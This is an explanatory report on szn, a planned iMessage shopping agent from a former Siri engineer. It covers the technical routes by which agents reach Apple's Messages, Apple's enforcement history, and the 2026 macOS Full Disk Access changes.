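# szn, the iMessage shopping agent from a former Siri engineer

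## What szn is and what has been announced

szn is a personal AI agent that people use by text message. An agent, in this sense, is an AI system that takes actions for its user, such as clicking, paying or sending messages, as well as answering questions. Nikhil Gupta, a former Apple engineer who worked on the voice assistant Siri and on Apple Intelligence (Apple's set of generative AI features), announced szn in September 2026. Users write to it in iMessage, Apple's own messaging service. Gupta's plan is for szn to browse websites, buy things and deal with vendors, meaning shops and service providers, on the user's behalf, and to do so under its own name, email address and phone number.

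Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, reported the news about szn in his newsletter *Power On* on Sunday, 27 September 2026. Blake's *Ex-Apple Engineer Launching ‘szn’ iMessage AI Agent in October* (2026) appeared the same day. Three more accounts followed on 28 September: MacDailyNews' *Former Siri engineer launches iMessage AI agent ‘szn’ that can shop* (2026); Martin's *Un ancien d'Apple prépare szn, une IA capable d’agir dans iMessage* (2026), in French; and *前苹果Siri工程师推出AI智能体szn，可在iMessage中与用户互动* (2026), which the Chinese portal 凤凰网 took from the technology site IT Home. Blake and MacDailyNews both credit Gurman, and the four accounts overlap so heavily that their agreement adds little confirmation. Blake, MacDailyNews and IT Home describe no test of the product.

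Blake introduces Gupta as the engineer "behind" Apple Intelligence and Siri, which probably overstates Gupta's role, since large teams built both. MacDailyNews and Martin write only that Gupta worked on them. The coverage omits Gupta's job title, dates of employment and which part of Siri Gupta worked on, so the Apple background shows little more than familiarity with the field.

### The announced features

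Nearly everything known about szn describes what it will do. Some of these statements come from Gupta, and others are reporters' unattributed descriptions.

| Feature | What the coverage contains | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation in iMessage | No separate app at first; a dedicated app later | Reporters' description; the later app appears in MacDailyNews |
| Browsing and buying | szn browses the web and completes purchases | Reporters' description |
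| Contact with vendors | szn communicates with businesses for the user | Reporters' description |
| Its own identity | Each assistant has a name, an email address and a phone number | Gupta, according to 凤凰网 |
| Dedicated model | Each customer gets one | Gupta, according to 凤凰网 |
| Privacy | No training on personal data; controls that limit data use | Gupta, according to MacDailyNews |
| Apple services | Support for shared Notes, Find My and files in iCloud | Reporters' description |

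The claim that szn can "complete" a purchase is a strong one if the wording is exact, because it means szn handles payment rather than handing the user a filled basket. But the reporters name no shop where szn works and describe no order it has placed. The Chinese report mentions contacting a merchant, handling an order and making a booking as examples of what a user could ask for.

Martin treats szn's separate identity as the novel part of the service. With its own address, szn could write to a restaurant or repair shop and receive the reply without using its owner's mailbox. The accounts differ slightly on how it would present itself. Blake describes a digital representative that contacts people and replies independently, while Martin says it would answer some messages in its owner's name. Neither makes clear whether the person at the other end would know they were corresponding with software.

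"Dedicated model" is the vaguest item on the list. It could mean a model trained separately for each customer, a separate running copy of a common model, or a private store of notes attached to a shared model. These arrangements differ greatly in cost and in the protection they give. Gupta's privacy promises are just as vague, and MacDailyNews points out that no independent party has audited them.

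Apple's Notes app holds written notes and lets several people work on the same one, Find My shows the location of devices and of people who have agreed to share theirs, and iCloud stores files online. The word "shared" in the coverage suggests that szn would see only the notes a user shares with it. It is unclear how far the same limit applies to location and files.

Reporters covering the announcement have added a few points of their own. IT Home's writer says an agent that handles payment details and writes to outsiders raises concerns about privacy, security and the limits of its authority. Gurman, whom Blake quotes, expects some reaction from Apple, which has shut down unofficial iMessage services before.

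### What remains undisclosed

The September coverage leaves out most of what a customer would need to know before signing up:

- The price. MacDailyNews notes that the reporting contained none, and IT Home's writer was still waiting for the company to explain how it will charge.
- The countries where szn will be available.
- The underlying model. Gupta's company may have trained one itself or may rent one from a large AI laboratory; Blake, MacDailyNews and IT Home name no supplier.
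- The means of payment. szn might use the customer's own card, a substitute card number with a limit on it, or an account of the company's that bills the customer afterwards.
- The connection to iMessage. Apple has approved at least one agent, Poke, through its official channel for businesses, as AppleInsider (2026) reported, but whether szn uses that channel is not public.
- The user's control over each action. The same three accounts mention no confirmation step, a point at which the agent must stop until the user approves. IT Home's writer does mention one in a different product, OpenAI's ChatGPT for Mac, which can draft replies to iMessages but needs the user's approval to send them.

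Some of these gaps are normal for a product a few weeks from release. The last three matter more because they concern whether szn can keep running, how easily a mistake can happen and who pays for it.

### Launch status

By 28 September, people could register for early access on the company's site, with a broader launch to follow in October, according to MacDailyNews. 凤凰网 reports the same timetable and describes the first stage as an early trial for some users. A few people may therefore have used szn before October, but the coverage doesn't mention any of them.

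It is unclear whether szn has launched. Searches in English up to early December 2026 found no report about it dated later than September, and did not find the company's own site. A small release by invitation could easily have gone unnoticed, and there may be coverage in other languages. The lack of reports is slight evidence against a wide public opening, since several sites picked up the announcement within a day and some of them would probably have covered an opening too. On October 28, Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI expanding ChatGPT dot access to iMessage and RCS* that OpenAI, a large competitor, was extending its own agent to iMessage.

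### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot open a web page or pay for anything on its own. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to ordinary software that can do these things and lets its output control that software. In June 2026, Mike Rockwell, who leads Siri engineering at Apple, described an agent as running on "a loop of information coming in, making decisions, and then taking action", according to MacRumors' *Apple Could Build an OpenClaw Competitor Eventually* (2026).

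Suppose a user asks for the same coffee filters as last time, for under $15, delivered to the office by Friday. szn's internal design is not public, but a typical agent would handle the request roughly like this:

1. The software gives the model the user's message along with standing instructions, any stored notes that seem relevant (the office address, the brand) and a list of available tools. A tool is an operation that the software can perform, such as opening a page, clicking a button or sending an email.
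2. The model writes a request for one of the tools, for instance to search a shop's website for the filters.
3. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, as the text of the page or a picture of it.
4. The model compares the result with the task and picks the next action. If the filters cost $18, that may be a search at another shop. If they cost $12 and will arrive on Thursday, it may be a click on the order button.
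5. The cycle repeats until the order has gone through, or until the agent gets stuck and asks the user for help.

The agent's memory is stored outside the model. Using a model does not normally change it, so the software saves text and puts it back into the model's input later, when it seems useful. An agent can therefore use a customer's shoe size without anyone having trained a model on it, and a company can keep a promise not to train on personal data while still storing a lot of it.

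Checking the result of each action matters because errors accumulate. An agent that got each step right 98% of the time, and never noticed or fixed a mistake, would complete a thirty-step purchase correctly only about 55% of the time (0.98^30). An agent that notices it has put the wrong size in the basket can go back and change it. After payment, fixing the mistake is harder and may involve a return or an argument with the shop.

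The Computer History Museum traces this ambition to the team that created Siri, who imagined a general-purpose "do" engine. Apple built only part of it. According to the museum, generative AI has made fluent conversation possible, but many components and online services still have to be joined into one smooth process. For szn, these would include shops' websites, a way to pay, email, a phone line and Apple's own services. Other companies control most of these and can change them without asking Gupta.

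### iMessage and end-to-end encryption

Apple introduced iMessage in 2011 to send messages over the internet between Apple devices through the Messages app. The app also handles SMS, the phone networks' older text service, and RCS, its newer replacement, so not every conversation in Messages uses iMessage. Using Messages is an advantage for szn because iPhone owners already have the app and know how to use it, so they don't need to install anything.

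iMessage uses end-to-end encryption, which means that only the sending and receiving devices can undo the scrambling of a message. Each device creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key to itself and registers the public one with Apple. When someone sends a message, the sender's phone looks up the public keys of the recipient's devices and encrypts a copy for each of them, and only the private key on the device can unlock that copy. Apple's servers pass the copies along without being able to read them.

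iMessage's encryption protects a message in transit but does not limit what the recipient does with it. In a conversation with szn, the recipient is szn, whose software has to read the request to act on it. So even if the thread runs over ordinary iMessage and Apple cannot see the order for coffee filters, the company behind szn can have the full text. The encryption also does not cover the web pages the agent visits or the emails it sends to vendors.

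A related concern is the privacy of people who message the user. Fortune (2026) covered a plugin that lets ChatGPT read a user's conversations in Messages. Paul Walsh, a security and privacy expert, objected that people writing to such a user would never learn that a third party was in the conversation. OpenAI replied that the plugin runs locally by default, reads messages only when the user explicitly asks, and does not automatically upload or index the message history. szn, as announced, is a contact that the user writes to, and Blake, MacDailyNews and IT Home do not mention any access to the user's other conversations. A user could still paste a friend's message into the thread without the friend's knowledge.

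## How a third-party agent can send and receive iMessages

Apple offers no general public interface for iMessage bots. On Telegram, a developer can register a bot in a few minutes, and anyone can then write to it. According to Apple's December 2025 notice *Messages & Privacy*, iMessage is for talking with family and friends, not for commercial activity. Developers can build small apps that open inside the Messages app, but these come as part of an ordinary iPhone app and run when the user opens them. They cannot act as a contact that people write to, and szn is meant to start without an app of its own.

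A company has four ways to connect an agent to people in Apple's Messages app. It can apply to Messages for Business, Apple's official channel for companies to talk to their customers. It can use a relay, which passes messages between an ordinary iMessage account and other software. It can write software that poses as an Apple device. Or it can use SMS or RCS, whose messages appear in the same app.

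News coverage that uses the word "iMessage" gives little indication of how an agent sends and receives messages. Christoffel (2026) wrote in *Apple’s Messages app on iPhone now has a third-party AI agent* that the agent Poke had come "directly into iMessage", but Poke uses Messages for Business, which Apple treats as a separate service. Reports that szn works "in iMessage" may be just as imprecise.

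### Messages for Business

Apple built this channel so that airlines, shops, hotels and similar companies could answer their customers in Messages. Apple's guidance for companies is undated and still uses the older name Business Chat, so some details may have changed. Together with a newer privacy notice, it gives roughly this sequence:

1. The company picks a messaging service provider, a firm whose software connects to Apple's system. Apple had integrated more than 20 of them when it wrote the guidance.
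2. The company registers with Apple, names its provider, accepts Apple's terms and uploads its branding. Apple then decides whether to approve it.
3. A customer starts a conversation, for instance from the company's entry in Maps. Apple passes the message on with a session identifier, so the company does not automatically get the customer's phone number.
4. The provider routes the message to a member of staff or to an automated assistant. The assistant has to connect through the provider, because Apple does not let it use the underlying interface directly.
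5. The reply travels back the same way. On the customer's screen, the messages that the customer sends to a business have a grey background, which distinguishes them from iMessages and SMS.

The rules in the guidance suit a help desk better than a personal agent. Customers must be able to reach a human, and Apple would not approve a service that used only bots. A company may reply only while a conversation is active, and once the customer ends it, the company must wait for the customer to write again. Apple also excluded group chats and conversations between businesses.

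A company can message a customer first only if the customer has given it a phone number and permission to send Business Updates, such as details of a purchase. An agent could probably also send a reminder in a thread that its user has left open, since Apple's rule concerns conversations that the customer has ended. Neither would let the agent message someone who had never contacted it.

Apple's design guidance for the channel describes features that are useful for shopping, including quick-reply buttons, lists of items to choose from, a picker for delivery times and Apple Pay requests. If a user asked for coffee filters, the agent could list several packs and wait for the user to tap one before ordering, though the company would still have to build this confirmation step.

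Messages for Business conversations are not end-to-end encrypted. In its privacy notice, dated February 2026, Apple describes one encrypted connection between the customer's device and Apple's servers and another between Apple and the business. Apple says it doesn't read these conversations, but the two connections meet at its servers. A customer who messages an agent this way therefore relies on both Apple's and the agent company's promises about content.

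#### The approval of Poke

Poke, a personal agent from a startup called The Interaction Company of California, became the first AI agent on the platform on 4 June 2026. It had already been running over SMS and Telegram, and over WhatsApp in some countries. According to InternetUA's *Apple інтегрує сторонній ШІ в iMessage* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, Apple's review took several months. Apple set these conditions:

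- Poke must identify itself clearly as an AI, so that users do not mistake it for a person.
- Live human support must be available when a user needs it.
- The interface must follow Apple's design rules. Web links, for example, appear only as preview cards, and buttons have Apple's style.

The requirement for live support matches the older guidance, which suggests that Apple mostly fitted Poke into its existing rules rather than writing new ones for agents. The requirement also reduces users' privacy, because support staff who take over a conversation will normally need to read some of it.

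Interaction also pays Apple. AppleInsider quoted co-founder Marvin von Hagen as saying "they charge us per user on the platform". The amount is not public, but InternetUA describes it as a fixed fee, well below what Meta charges outside agents on WhatsApp. If szn paid a similar fee, it would owe money even for customers who rarely bought anything.

Poke's approval is encouraging for szn because it shows that a small company can get through Apple's review. InternetUA puts the team behind Poke at ten people. But iGeeksBlog stresses that Apple has not opened iMessage to every agent that wants to appear there, and that Poke had to fit the rules for business messaging. If Gupta applied only after Poke's approval in June, a review of similar length could easily have run past szn's planned October launch.

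### A relay on a Mac

Macs can send and receive iMessages too, and software on a Mac can read what arrives and control the Messages app. This is enough to build a relay without Apple's involvement. BlueBubbles, an open-source program that people use to reach their iMessages from Android phones and Windows computers, is a well-known example. A relay of this type works as follows:

1. The operator sets up a Mac and signs in to iMessage. The account can be the user's own or, for an agent like szn, one that belongs to the agent.
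2. Someone writes to that account. Apple's servers deliver the encrypted message, and the Mac unlocks it with its private key, exactly as it would for a human owner.
3. The Messages app saves the text in a database on the Mac's disk. macOS protects this file, so the operator has to give the relay Full Disk Access, a permission that lets an app read protected files, including the stored history of Messages.
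4. The relay notices the new entry and hands the text to the agent's software, which can run on the same Mac or on a server elsewhere.
5. The agent composes a reply, and the relay instructs the Messages app to send it. It can do this with AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling Mac apps.
6. The Messages app encrypts the reply and sends it. The recipient sees an ordinary iMessage.

OpenAI's plugin for ChatGPT on the Mac, released in August 2026, uses the same tools. The technology site tbreak reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg the plugin controls the Messages app through AppleScript and Accessibility tools, which Apple made to help people with disabilities use a Mac. It also needs Full Disk Access. But the plugin works on the owner's existing conversations, and the owner approves each message before it is sent, according to iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026).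 A relay for szn would run on a computer the customer never sees and would presumably send replies without anyone checking them.

A hobbyist could set up a single relay in an afternoon. According to clawproviders.pages.dev, an unofficial guide to OpenClaw (an open-source agent that people run on their own computers), the user needs a Mac with Messages, then grants Full Disk Access, enables iMessage in a settings file, starts the program and sends a test message.

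An iMessage account can use a phone number or an email address as its public contact, and recipients see which one it uses. szn could in principle serve everyone from one shared account and tell customers apart by the numbers they write from. But Gupta has promised each assistant its own phone number and email address. If those are also to work as iMessage addresses, the company has to register each one and keep it active on a device. Doing this for thousands of customers would require either a large stock of Macs and accounts or a supplier that has them.

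#### Where the encryption ends

With a relay, end-to-end encryption protects messages only as far as the Mac. *OpenClaw iMessage Integration*, another unofficial guide, from clawdbotmoltbot.pages.dev, explains that with BlueBubbles the Mac has to decrypt messages before OpenClaw can process them. The guide adds that the text stays on the owner's equipment unless the owner connects an outside AI model. Many owners do, since most people rent their models from large laboratories. If the agent's company also rents the relay, the relay's operator, the agent's company and the model's supplier may all handle readable text.

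Other people in the conversation cannot see any of this. A repair shop that received an iMessage from szn would see an ordinary message from a phone number or email address, with nothing in the app to show that software had written it. Walsh objected to ChatGPT's Mac plugin on similar grounds. The Freedom of the Press Foundation pointed out that this is partly a matter of trust between people, because a contact could always take screenshots and store them online. A relay makes that risk systematic. The szn user has at least chosen to write to software, which the repair shop may not have done.

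#### What can break

A relay depends on features that Apple designed for other purposes. Apple could change the access rights to the message data, as PhoneArena noted in its coverage of the ChatGPT plugin, or alter the database format in a routine update. It could also restrict the relay's accounts. Automated accounts that message many strangers are especially at risk because recipients can report unwanted messages to Apple. The Messages app can also sort unknown senders into a separate list, so a vendor might never notice szn's first message.

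The agent can also fail for ordinary technical reasons. If the Mac restarts and waits for a password, or the Messages app signs out, the agent stops sending and receiving messages, possibly in the middle of an order, until someone fixes the machine.

#### Hosted services

Companies such as Photon, Sendblue and Linq sell developers a ready-made connection to iMessage. The developer's software sends text to the service, which delivers it from an account or number that the service manages. Replies return the same way. The developer does not have to maintain Macs or accounts, and many services can fall back on SMS or RCS when a recipient has no iMessage.

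It is harder to establish how such a service works internally. A provider may run many relays or have some other arrangement. Vendors benefit from presenting their connection as stable and acceptable to Apple, so these claims need confirmation from Apple or from independent tests.

One prominent Linq customer is OpenAI, whose *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) name Linq as the third-party provider that sends and receives texts for dots, the always-on agents in ChatGPT. Since 28 October, some Pro subscribers in the United States have been able to text their dot over iMessage or RCS. The dot can also text first. *Your Google Messages chats are getting a ChatGPT upgrade* (Sood, 2026) gives the example of a dot telling its user that a product has dropped in price.

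This makes it much more plausible that a company could offer an agent like szn over iMessage through a supplier. It is weaker evidence that Apple has accepted the practice, because OpenAI does not explain in its notes how Linq reaches iMessage or whether Apple agreed. OpenAI says it tested the connection's security extensively, using its own models and outside firms, but the notes contain no results.

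OpenAI also allows a dot to exchange texts only with its own user, so strangers cannot text it instructions. szn is supposed to contact outsiders. If it did so over iMessage, it would be doing something OpenAI has so far ruled out for its own agent.

### Imitating an Apple device

Software can also connect directly to Apple's servers, without a Mac, if it can pass for software running on an Apple device. 凤凰网 gives Beeper Mini as the typical example. The messaging company Beeper released this Android app on 5 December 2023, and it let people send iMessages without owning an Apple device.

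When someone turns on iMessage, their iPhone registers with Apple by sending data that identify it as a genuine device, proving that it controls a phone number and uploading its public keys. Beeper Mini reproduced these steps on Android, building on the work of a high-school student who had reconstructed Apple's protocol. The app sent a text message to Apple to verify the phone number, created its own keys and registered them with identification data that made the phone look like Apple hardware. Apple's servers then delivered iMessages to the Android phone as they would to an iPhone.

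This was technically cleaner than a relay. The private keys stayed on the user's phone, so Beeper could offer end-to-end encryption without a Mac in the middle reading every message.

Apple blocked Beeper's app on 8 December, three days after its launch, saying it had acted against techniques that used fake credentials to access iMessage. Beeper restored partial service within days, but users had to sign in with an Apple Account and for a time could not use their phone numbers. After further disruptions, Beeper turned to registration data from real Macs. Before the end of the month, it announced that it had no plans to respond if Apple blocked its latest version.

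Apple had the advantage because every device must register with its servers. It could refuse registrations that looked counterfeit without changing anything on customers' phones, while Beeper had to find and distribute a new workaround each time. This check alone would not stop a relay, which runs the real Messages app on a real Mac. To stop relays, Apple would have to look at how accounts behave or change what software on a Mac can do.

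An agent company that imitated a device would also lose the privacy benefit that Beeper Mini had. The agent has to read its messages, so the company's servers would hold the keys and decrypt the messages. Because of this and Apple's quick reaction in 2023, imitation looks like a poor basis for a paid service. A company that wanted an ordinary iMessage thread would do better to use real Macs.

### SMS and RCS in the same app

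The simplest route avoids iMessage altogether. A company rents a phone number from a telecommunications service such as Twilio, and its customers write to that number from the Messages app:

1. The user's phone sends the text over the carrier's network as an SMS, or as RCS if both sides support it.
2. The carriers deliver it to the telecommunications service.
3. The service forwards the text over the internet to the agent's software.
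4. The reply goes back through the service and the carriers, and appears in the same thread.

An SMS agent does not need Apple's approval, but it is subject to consent rules and carrier requirements. Pally, which sells a competing assistant, warns that developers who build on Twilio must handle these themselves. In the United States, carriers expect companies to register their numbers and the purpose of their texts. An SMS agent can technically text anyone first, but unrequested texts to strangers can break consent rules and lead carriers to filter its messages.

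SMS has no end-to-end encryption, so the carriers and the telecommunications service can read the text before the agent receives it. With RCS, end-to-end encryption between two people depends on their phones and carriers, and it may not cover messages that a company receives through a provider. In either case, the text would be readable at the agent's end.

For an agent that deals with outsiders, SMS has the large advantage of reaching nearly any mobile phone. Many restaurants and repair shops already take texts on an ordinary number. The same number can often handle voice calls, which fits szn's promise of a phone number better than any iMessage feature does.

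### Comparing the routes with szn's description

The table assumes that the agent's software runs on a company's servers, as szn's presumably will.

| Route | Who must approve | Who can start a conversation | Where end-to-end encryption ends | What can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages for Business | Apple, with an approved messaging provider | The customer; the company only with permission for Business Updates | There is none; Apple's servers link two separately encrypted connections | Apple can change its terms or fees, or withdraw approval |
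| Relay on a Mac or hosted service | No formal approval for the relay itself; a hosted service has its own terms | Either side | At the relay, which decrypts every message | Apple can restrict accounts or Mac permissions; updates, sign-outs or a supplier's failure |
| Imitation of an Apple device | Nobody has approved it | Either side | At the machine that holds the keys | Apple can reject the registration |
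| SMS or RCS | Carriers and the telecommunications service | Either side, within consent rules | SMS has none; RCS varies | Carriers can filter texts or suspend the number |

Gupta has announced two kinds of conversation for szn, one with its customer and one with outsiders, and they place different demands on the connection. For the second kind, Blake describes an assistant that contacts other people and replies to them independently.

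szn could talk with customers over any of the four routes. On Messages for Business, the customer would tap a link and write first, and szn could then reply in the same thread. The individual names Gupta has promised might fit awkwardly because the branding belongs to the registered company, but the assistant could introduce itself by name in its messages.

szn could not use Messages for Business to write first to a restaurant or a plumber it had never dealt with, because the customer has to start the exchange or give permission. Apple's older guidance also rules out conversations between businesses. This is an inference from Apple's rules, as neither Apple nor Gupta has commented on szn's case. szn could still use the channel for its customers and contact vendors by email, SMS or phone. The announced email address and phone number would fit that design.

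A relay would allow both kinds of conversation over iMessage, at least with vendors who use Apple devices. Gupta's agent is supposed to work with Notes and locations that customers share with it, which also hints at a relay because people normally share these with someone else's Apple Account. If szn gets access that way, it needs its own Apple Accounts, and the same accounts could send and receive iMessages from a Mac. However, the company might have found another way to get the data.

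Apple's approval would be a selling point, and Interaction advertised Poke's on the day it came through. The September coverage mentions no such approval for szn, which is slight evidence that szn doesn't use Messages for Business, although a company might also keep quiet while Apple was reviewing its application.

On this evidence, szn is somewhat more likely to message customers through a relay, probably from a hosted service, than through Messages for Business. Email, SMS and phone calls are more practical for reaching vendors. The first customers could partly settle the question by checking the colour of the messages they send to szn. Grey would mean Messages for Business, green would mean SMS or RCS, and blue would mean real iMessage. If the messages are blue, only the company or its supplier could explain how the connection works.

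## Whether Apple will let szn operate

Apple's treatment of Beeper Mini makes szn's future uncertain. MacDailyNews quotes Gurman as saying of szn, "We'll see how the tech giant reacts this time." By early December 2026, there were no reports that Apple had acted against szn or commented on it.

The argument that Apple will block szn has four premises:

1. szn sends and receives iMessages by a route that Apple has not approved.
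2. Apple's terms forbid this use of iMessage.
3. Apple enforces those terms against services like szn.
4. Apple has a reason to keep such agents out.

Apple's spam detection could automatically block szn's accounts without anyone at Apple having made a decision about the company.

### szn's route

The argument applies fully only if szn uses a relay, which is far from certain. On Messages for Business, Apple would decide during the review whether to allow szn, and with SMS or RCS the carriers would matter more than Apple.

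szn may not rely on a relay. Gupta worked at Apple and probably knows how it treats unofficial access, and Poke's approval offered an official alternative. The lack of news about a public launch in October could mean that the company was waiting for Apple's answer, but it could equally mean an ordinary delay.

### Apple's terms for iMessage

In its privacy notice for Messages, Apple describes iMessage as a service for family and friends that "is not for conducting commercial activities or disseminating unwanted messages". Apple adds that "iMessage misuse may result in service limitations."

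On a plain reading, this covers a company that sells an assistant and delivers it over iMessage. The company could reply that its customers asked for the messages. But Apple lists commercial activities separately from unwanted messages, and the customers' consent addresses only the latter.

szn has a better defence for its messages to vendors. People use iMessage to ask a plumber for a quote all the time, and Apple does not seem to mind. An assistant that sends the same question for its owner is arguably doing nothing more commercial than that. The defence is weaker for the conversation between szn and its customer, since that conversation is the product.

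Apple does not define commercial activity in the notice, and "may result in service limitations" could mean anything from a temporary restriction to a permanent ban. The terms give Apple grounds to block szn but do not require it to.

### How Apple enforces the terms

Apple cannot read iMessages in transit, so it has to judge accounts by their behaviour and by what recipients report. Its privacy notice allows it to keep the information in spam reports and use it to prevent fraud and abuse.

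The most detailed description of a ban comes from Lindy, a company that sells an AI assistant for work. Aziz (2026) recounts in *iMessage API* that Lindy first ran its whole iMessage service from one Mac Mini in Las Vegas, with one iPhone and one Apple account. Its engineers had estimated that an account could handle 100 to 500 messages an hour, and they expected a few hundred a day. Far more arrived on launch day, and Apple permanently banned the account after about half a day.

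Aziz, who works for Lindy, thinks Apple banned the account because it was new, had a high volume of messages, wrote to few different people and sent many more messages than it received. This is a guess, because Apple publishes no limits and gave Lindy no way to appeal. Lindy's report of the ban is more credible than most of what companies write about their own products, because the ban is embarrassing for Lindy.

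A business owner described something similar in *iMessage*, a post on Apple's support forum. The owner had scheduled a large batch of messages to customers who had all given permission. Several reported the messages as spam anyway, and the owner's iMessage service appeared to be permanently blocked. This is only one owner's account, but it suggests that permission from recipients offers little protection once some of them complain.

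The evidence on the other side is that companies selling access to iMessage have stayed in business. After the ban, Lindy moved to one of them, Linq, and rebuilt its connection in four hours. By April 2026 it was using eight phone numbers and had changed how its assistant behaved in order to look less like a spammer:

- New users have to text the assistant first.
- Each number has a daily limit on messages.
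- The assistant shows the "typing" bubble while it works, because every "still working on it" message would worsen the ratio of sent to received messages.
- If Linq fails to deliver a message, Lindy sends it by SMS.

Aziz concedes that Apple could still end the arrangement at any time.

Another supplier, Chert, opened in spring 2026 with backing from the startup investor Y Combinator. *Launch HN*, founders Gary and Ian's announcement on the forum Hacker News, offered businesses up to hundreds of iMessage lines. One of the founders told readers that Apple would not ban Chert because it did nothing that counted as spam or abuse. Many readers disagreed, and one quoted Apple's sentence about commercial activities. A commenter with more than a decade in the messaging industry called the founder's reasoning naive. The commenter wrote that companies have long sent business messages over channels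 meant for individuals to avoid fees and checks, and that the industry has become much better at stopping them, whether or not the messages are spam.

OpenAI's use of Linq is the best evidence that Apple tolerates at least some relays. Apple almost certainly noticed the launch of texting for ChatGPT's dots, which Hall and others covered within a day. Five weeks later, no one had reported a block. Apple may have decided to tolerate the connection, may have a private agreement with OpenAI or Linq, or may not have acted yet. Sood describes the feature as a preview, so the volume may still be small.

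These cases suggest that Apple mostly bans individual accounts that appear to send spam and leaves the suppliers alone. Beeper Mini was different because it imitated a device.

szn's plan to give each assistant its own phone number would help in one respect, since each number would carry the messages of only one customer. But if those numbers were also iMessage accounts, the company would be registering many new accounts that each wrote to very few people, and Aziz lists both newness and a small circle of recipients as warning signs. Messages to vendors carry a further risk. A restaurant that did not expect a text from an unknown assistant could report it, and unlike szn's customer it has no stake in keeping the account alive.

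### How Apple's stance on agents changed in 2026

Apple's public position became stricter over the year, though much more towards agents on people's own Macs than towards agents that people text. In June it admitted Poke to its business channel. On 20 August, OpenAI released the plugin that lets ChatGPT work with Messages on the Mac. *Apple faces privacy questions as OpenAI's ChatGPT gains control of iMessage* (MacDailyNews, 2026) reports that the plugin can read, write and send messages, and search and summarise old conversations. The article also cites Gurman's point that the feature could heighten privacy concerns for Apple, which has long advertised privacy as a strength of its products.

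#### The dispute over Muse

Weeks later, Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can send emails, fill in forms and book trips. Jason Aten, who writes for the business magazine *Inc*, reported that Muse had referred to a private Messages conversation that he believed it had no permission to read. Meta replied that this access was optional. According to Alcolea's summary of the reply in *Apple está empezando a cortar el acceso a los agentes de IA* (2026), Muse can read Messages only if the user grants it Full Disk Access and switches on a separate setting.

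What happened on Aten's Mac is still unclear. In *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, Heer (2026) reviewed the published accounts and found Aten's description confusing. Aten had declined to connect Messages but later found the connection enabled in Muse's settings. Aten also seemed to suggest that Muse could still read messages after Full Disk Access had been turned on and then off again. If so, Heer points out, macOS itself may have a security flaw. Jeff Johnson, a Mac developer, tried to reproduce the events and concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point.

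Johnson's conclusion is plausible, given how the permission works. If Johnson is right, Muse did not break through the Mac's protections, but it is still unclear why the setting that Aten had declined was on. It would also mean that a technology writer gave an agent access to a private message history without realising it, which is a good argument for clearer warnings.

#### Apple's notice on Full Disk Access

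On 2 October, Apple told developers that it would tighten the Full Disk Access permission. *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls* (Voorhees, 2026) reported that Apple gave the dangers of AI agents as its reason. In the notice, which Heer reproduces, Apple said that some developers were using the permission in ways that could expose a user's files, mail, messages and browsing history without the user fully understanding it, and that this could also harm the people the user was writing to. In future, users would be able to grant the permission only through "very explicit user action".

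Apple did not mention Muse or Meta. Heer thinks the notice was clearly a response to Aten's story, and the timing makes that likely.

### What the macOS 27.3 controls affect

Apple introduced the promised controls on 16 November in the second test version of macOS 27.3. They change Full Disk Access and a second permission called Device Control and Data Access. In macOS 27.2, this second permission is a single switch that lets an app send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app, among other things. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) reports, citing the site 9to5Mac, that Apple is splitting this switch in two.

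| Access | What it is for | Change in the 27.3 beta | Whether a relay needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Disk Access | Reading protected files, including the Messages history | The default is now access to chosen folders; full access takes several confirmations and a password | Yes, or at least access to the Messages history |
| System and App Protection Override | Controlling other apps and automating tasks | A new category; the user can choose which apps the tool may control | Possibly, to send replies |
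| Accessibility | Assistive technology for people with disabilities | Apple handles permission through entitlements, which it grants to developers for particular purposes | Not normally; a relay is not assistive technology |

*Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026), a Mac developer's review of the beta, describes how much work it now takes to grant an app full access. The user has to find the app on the disk and decline the suggested option of choosing folders. They then have to click a red button for each type of data the app could reach, enter a password and confirm again. A red stop sign stays next to the app in the settings. Developers of backup software can ask Apple for an entitlement that spares new users most of these steps.

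These steps should discourage people from giving an agent their whole message history by accident. They would have little effect on a relay, because the permission applies to the Mac that runs it. In szn's case that Mac would belong to Gupta's company or its supplier, and the person clicking through the warnings would be an employee who knew what the software was for. Setting up each new machine would take a few minutes longer. Relays that already have the permission would not be affected, since Apple says that earlier permissions remain in effect.

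szn's customers would not see the new warnings either, because they install nothing on a Mac. The controls matter much more to Muse, to ChatGPT's plugin and to people who run OpenClaw on their own Macs.

The latest macOS beta may make a relay slightly easier to run. Tsai complained in November that apps had no way to tell the system which folders they needed, so developers had to write instructions for their users. Pandey (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, that the beta adds Private Folders, a feature that lets an app request particular sensitive folders instead of Full Disk Access. If the folder with the Messages history is among them, a relay could request only that folder.

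Apple would cause relays much more trouble if it limited Full Disk Access to approved types of software. Heer worried about this in October because Apple's notice mentioned only backup apps as a proper use. The beta's settings now describe the permission as meant for backup and security software, but a Mac's owner can still grant it to any software. If Apple did impose a stricter rule, a relay operator could keep its machines on an older version of macOS for some time.

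### Protecting users or protecting Siri

Apple says the controls are meant to protect its users and the people they write to, and their design fits that explanation reasonably well. They warn people and let them share less, but leave the final choice with the Mac's owner. Several people who had feared something harsher were relieved, including Viticci (2026) in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*. Tsai quotes the Apple commentator John Gruber as saying that the changes give users more control, not less.

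Heer points to an inconsistency in Apple's concern for the other people in a conversation. By default, an iPhone's iCloud backup includes message history that Apple can decrypt. Users can turn on stronger protection, but Apple can still read the other person's copy of a conversation if that person hasn't turned it on too.

The concern in the notice also applies only partly to szn, because a relay on the company's Mac would not hold a customer's conversations with friends. If Apple wanted to justify a block as a way to protect users, it would have a better case if it cited spam, or vendors who do not know they are writing to software.

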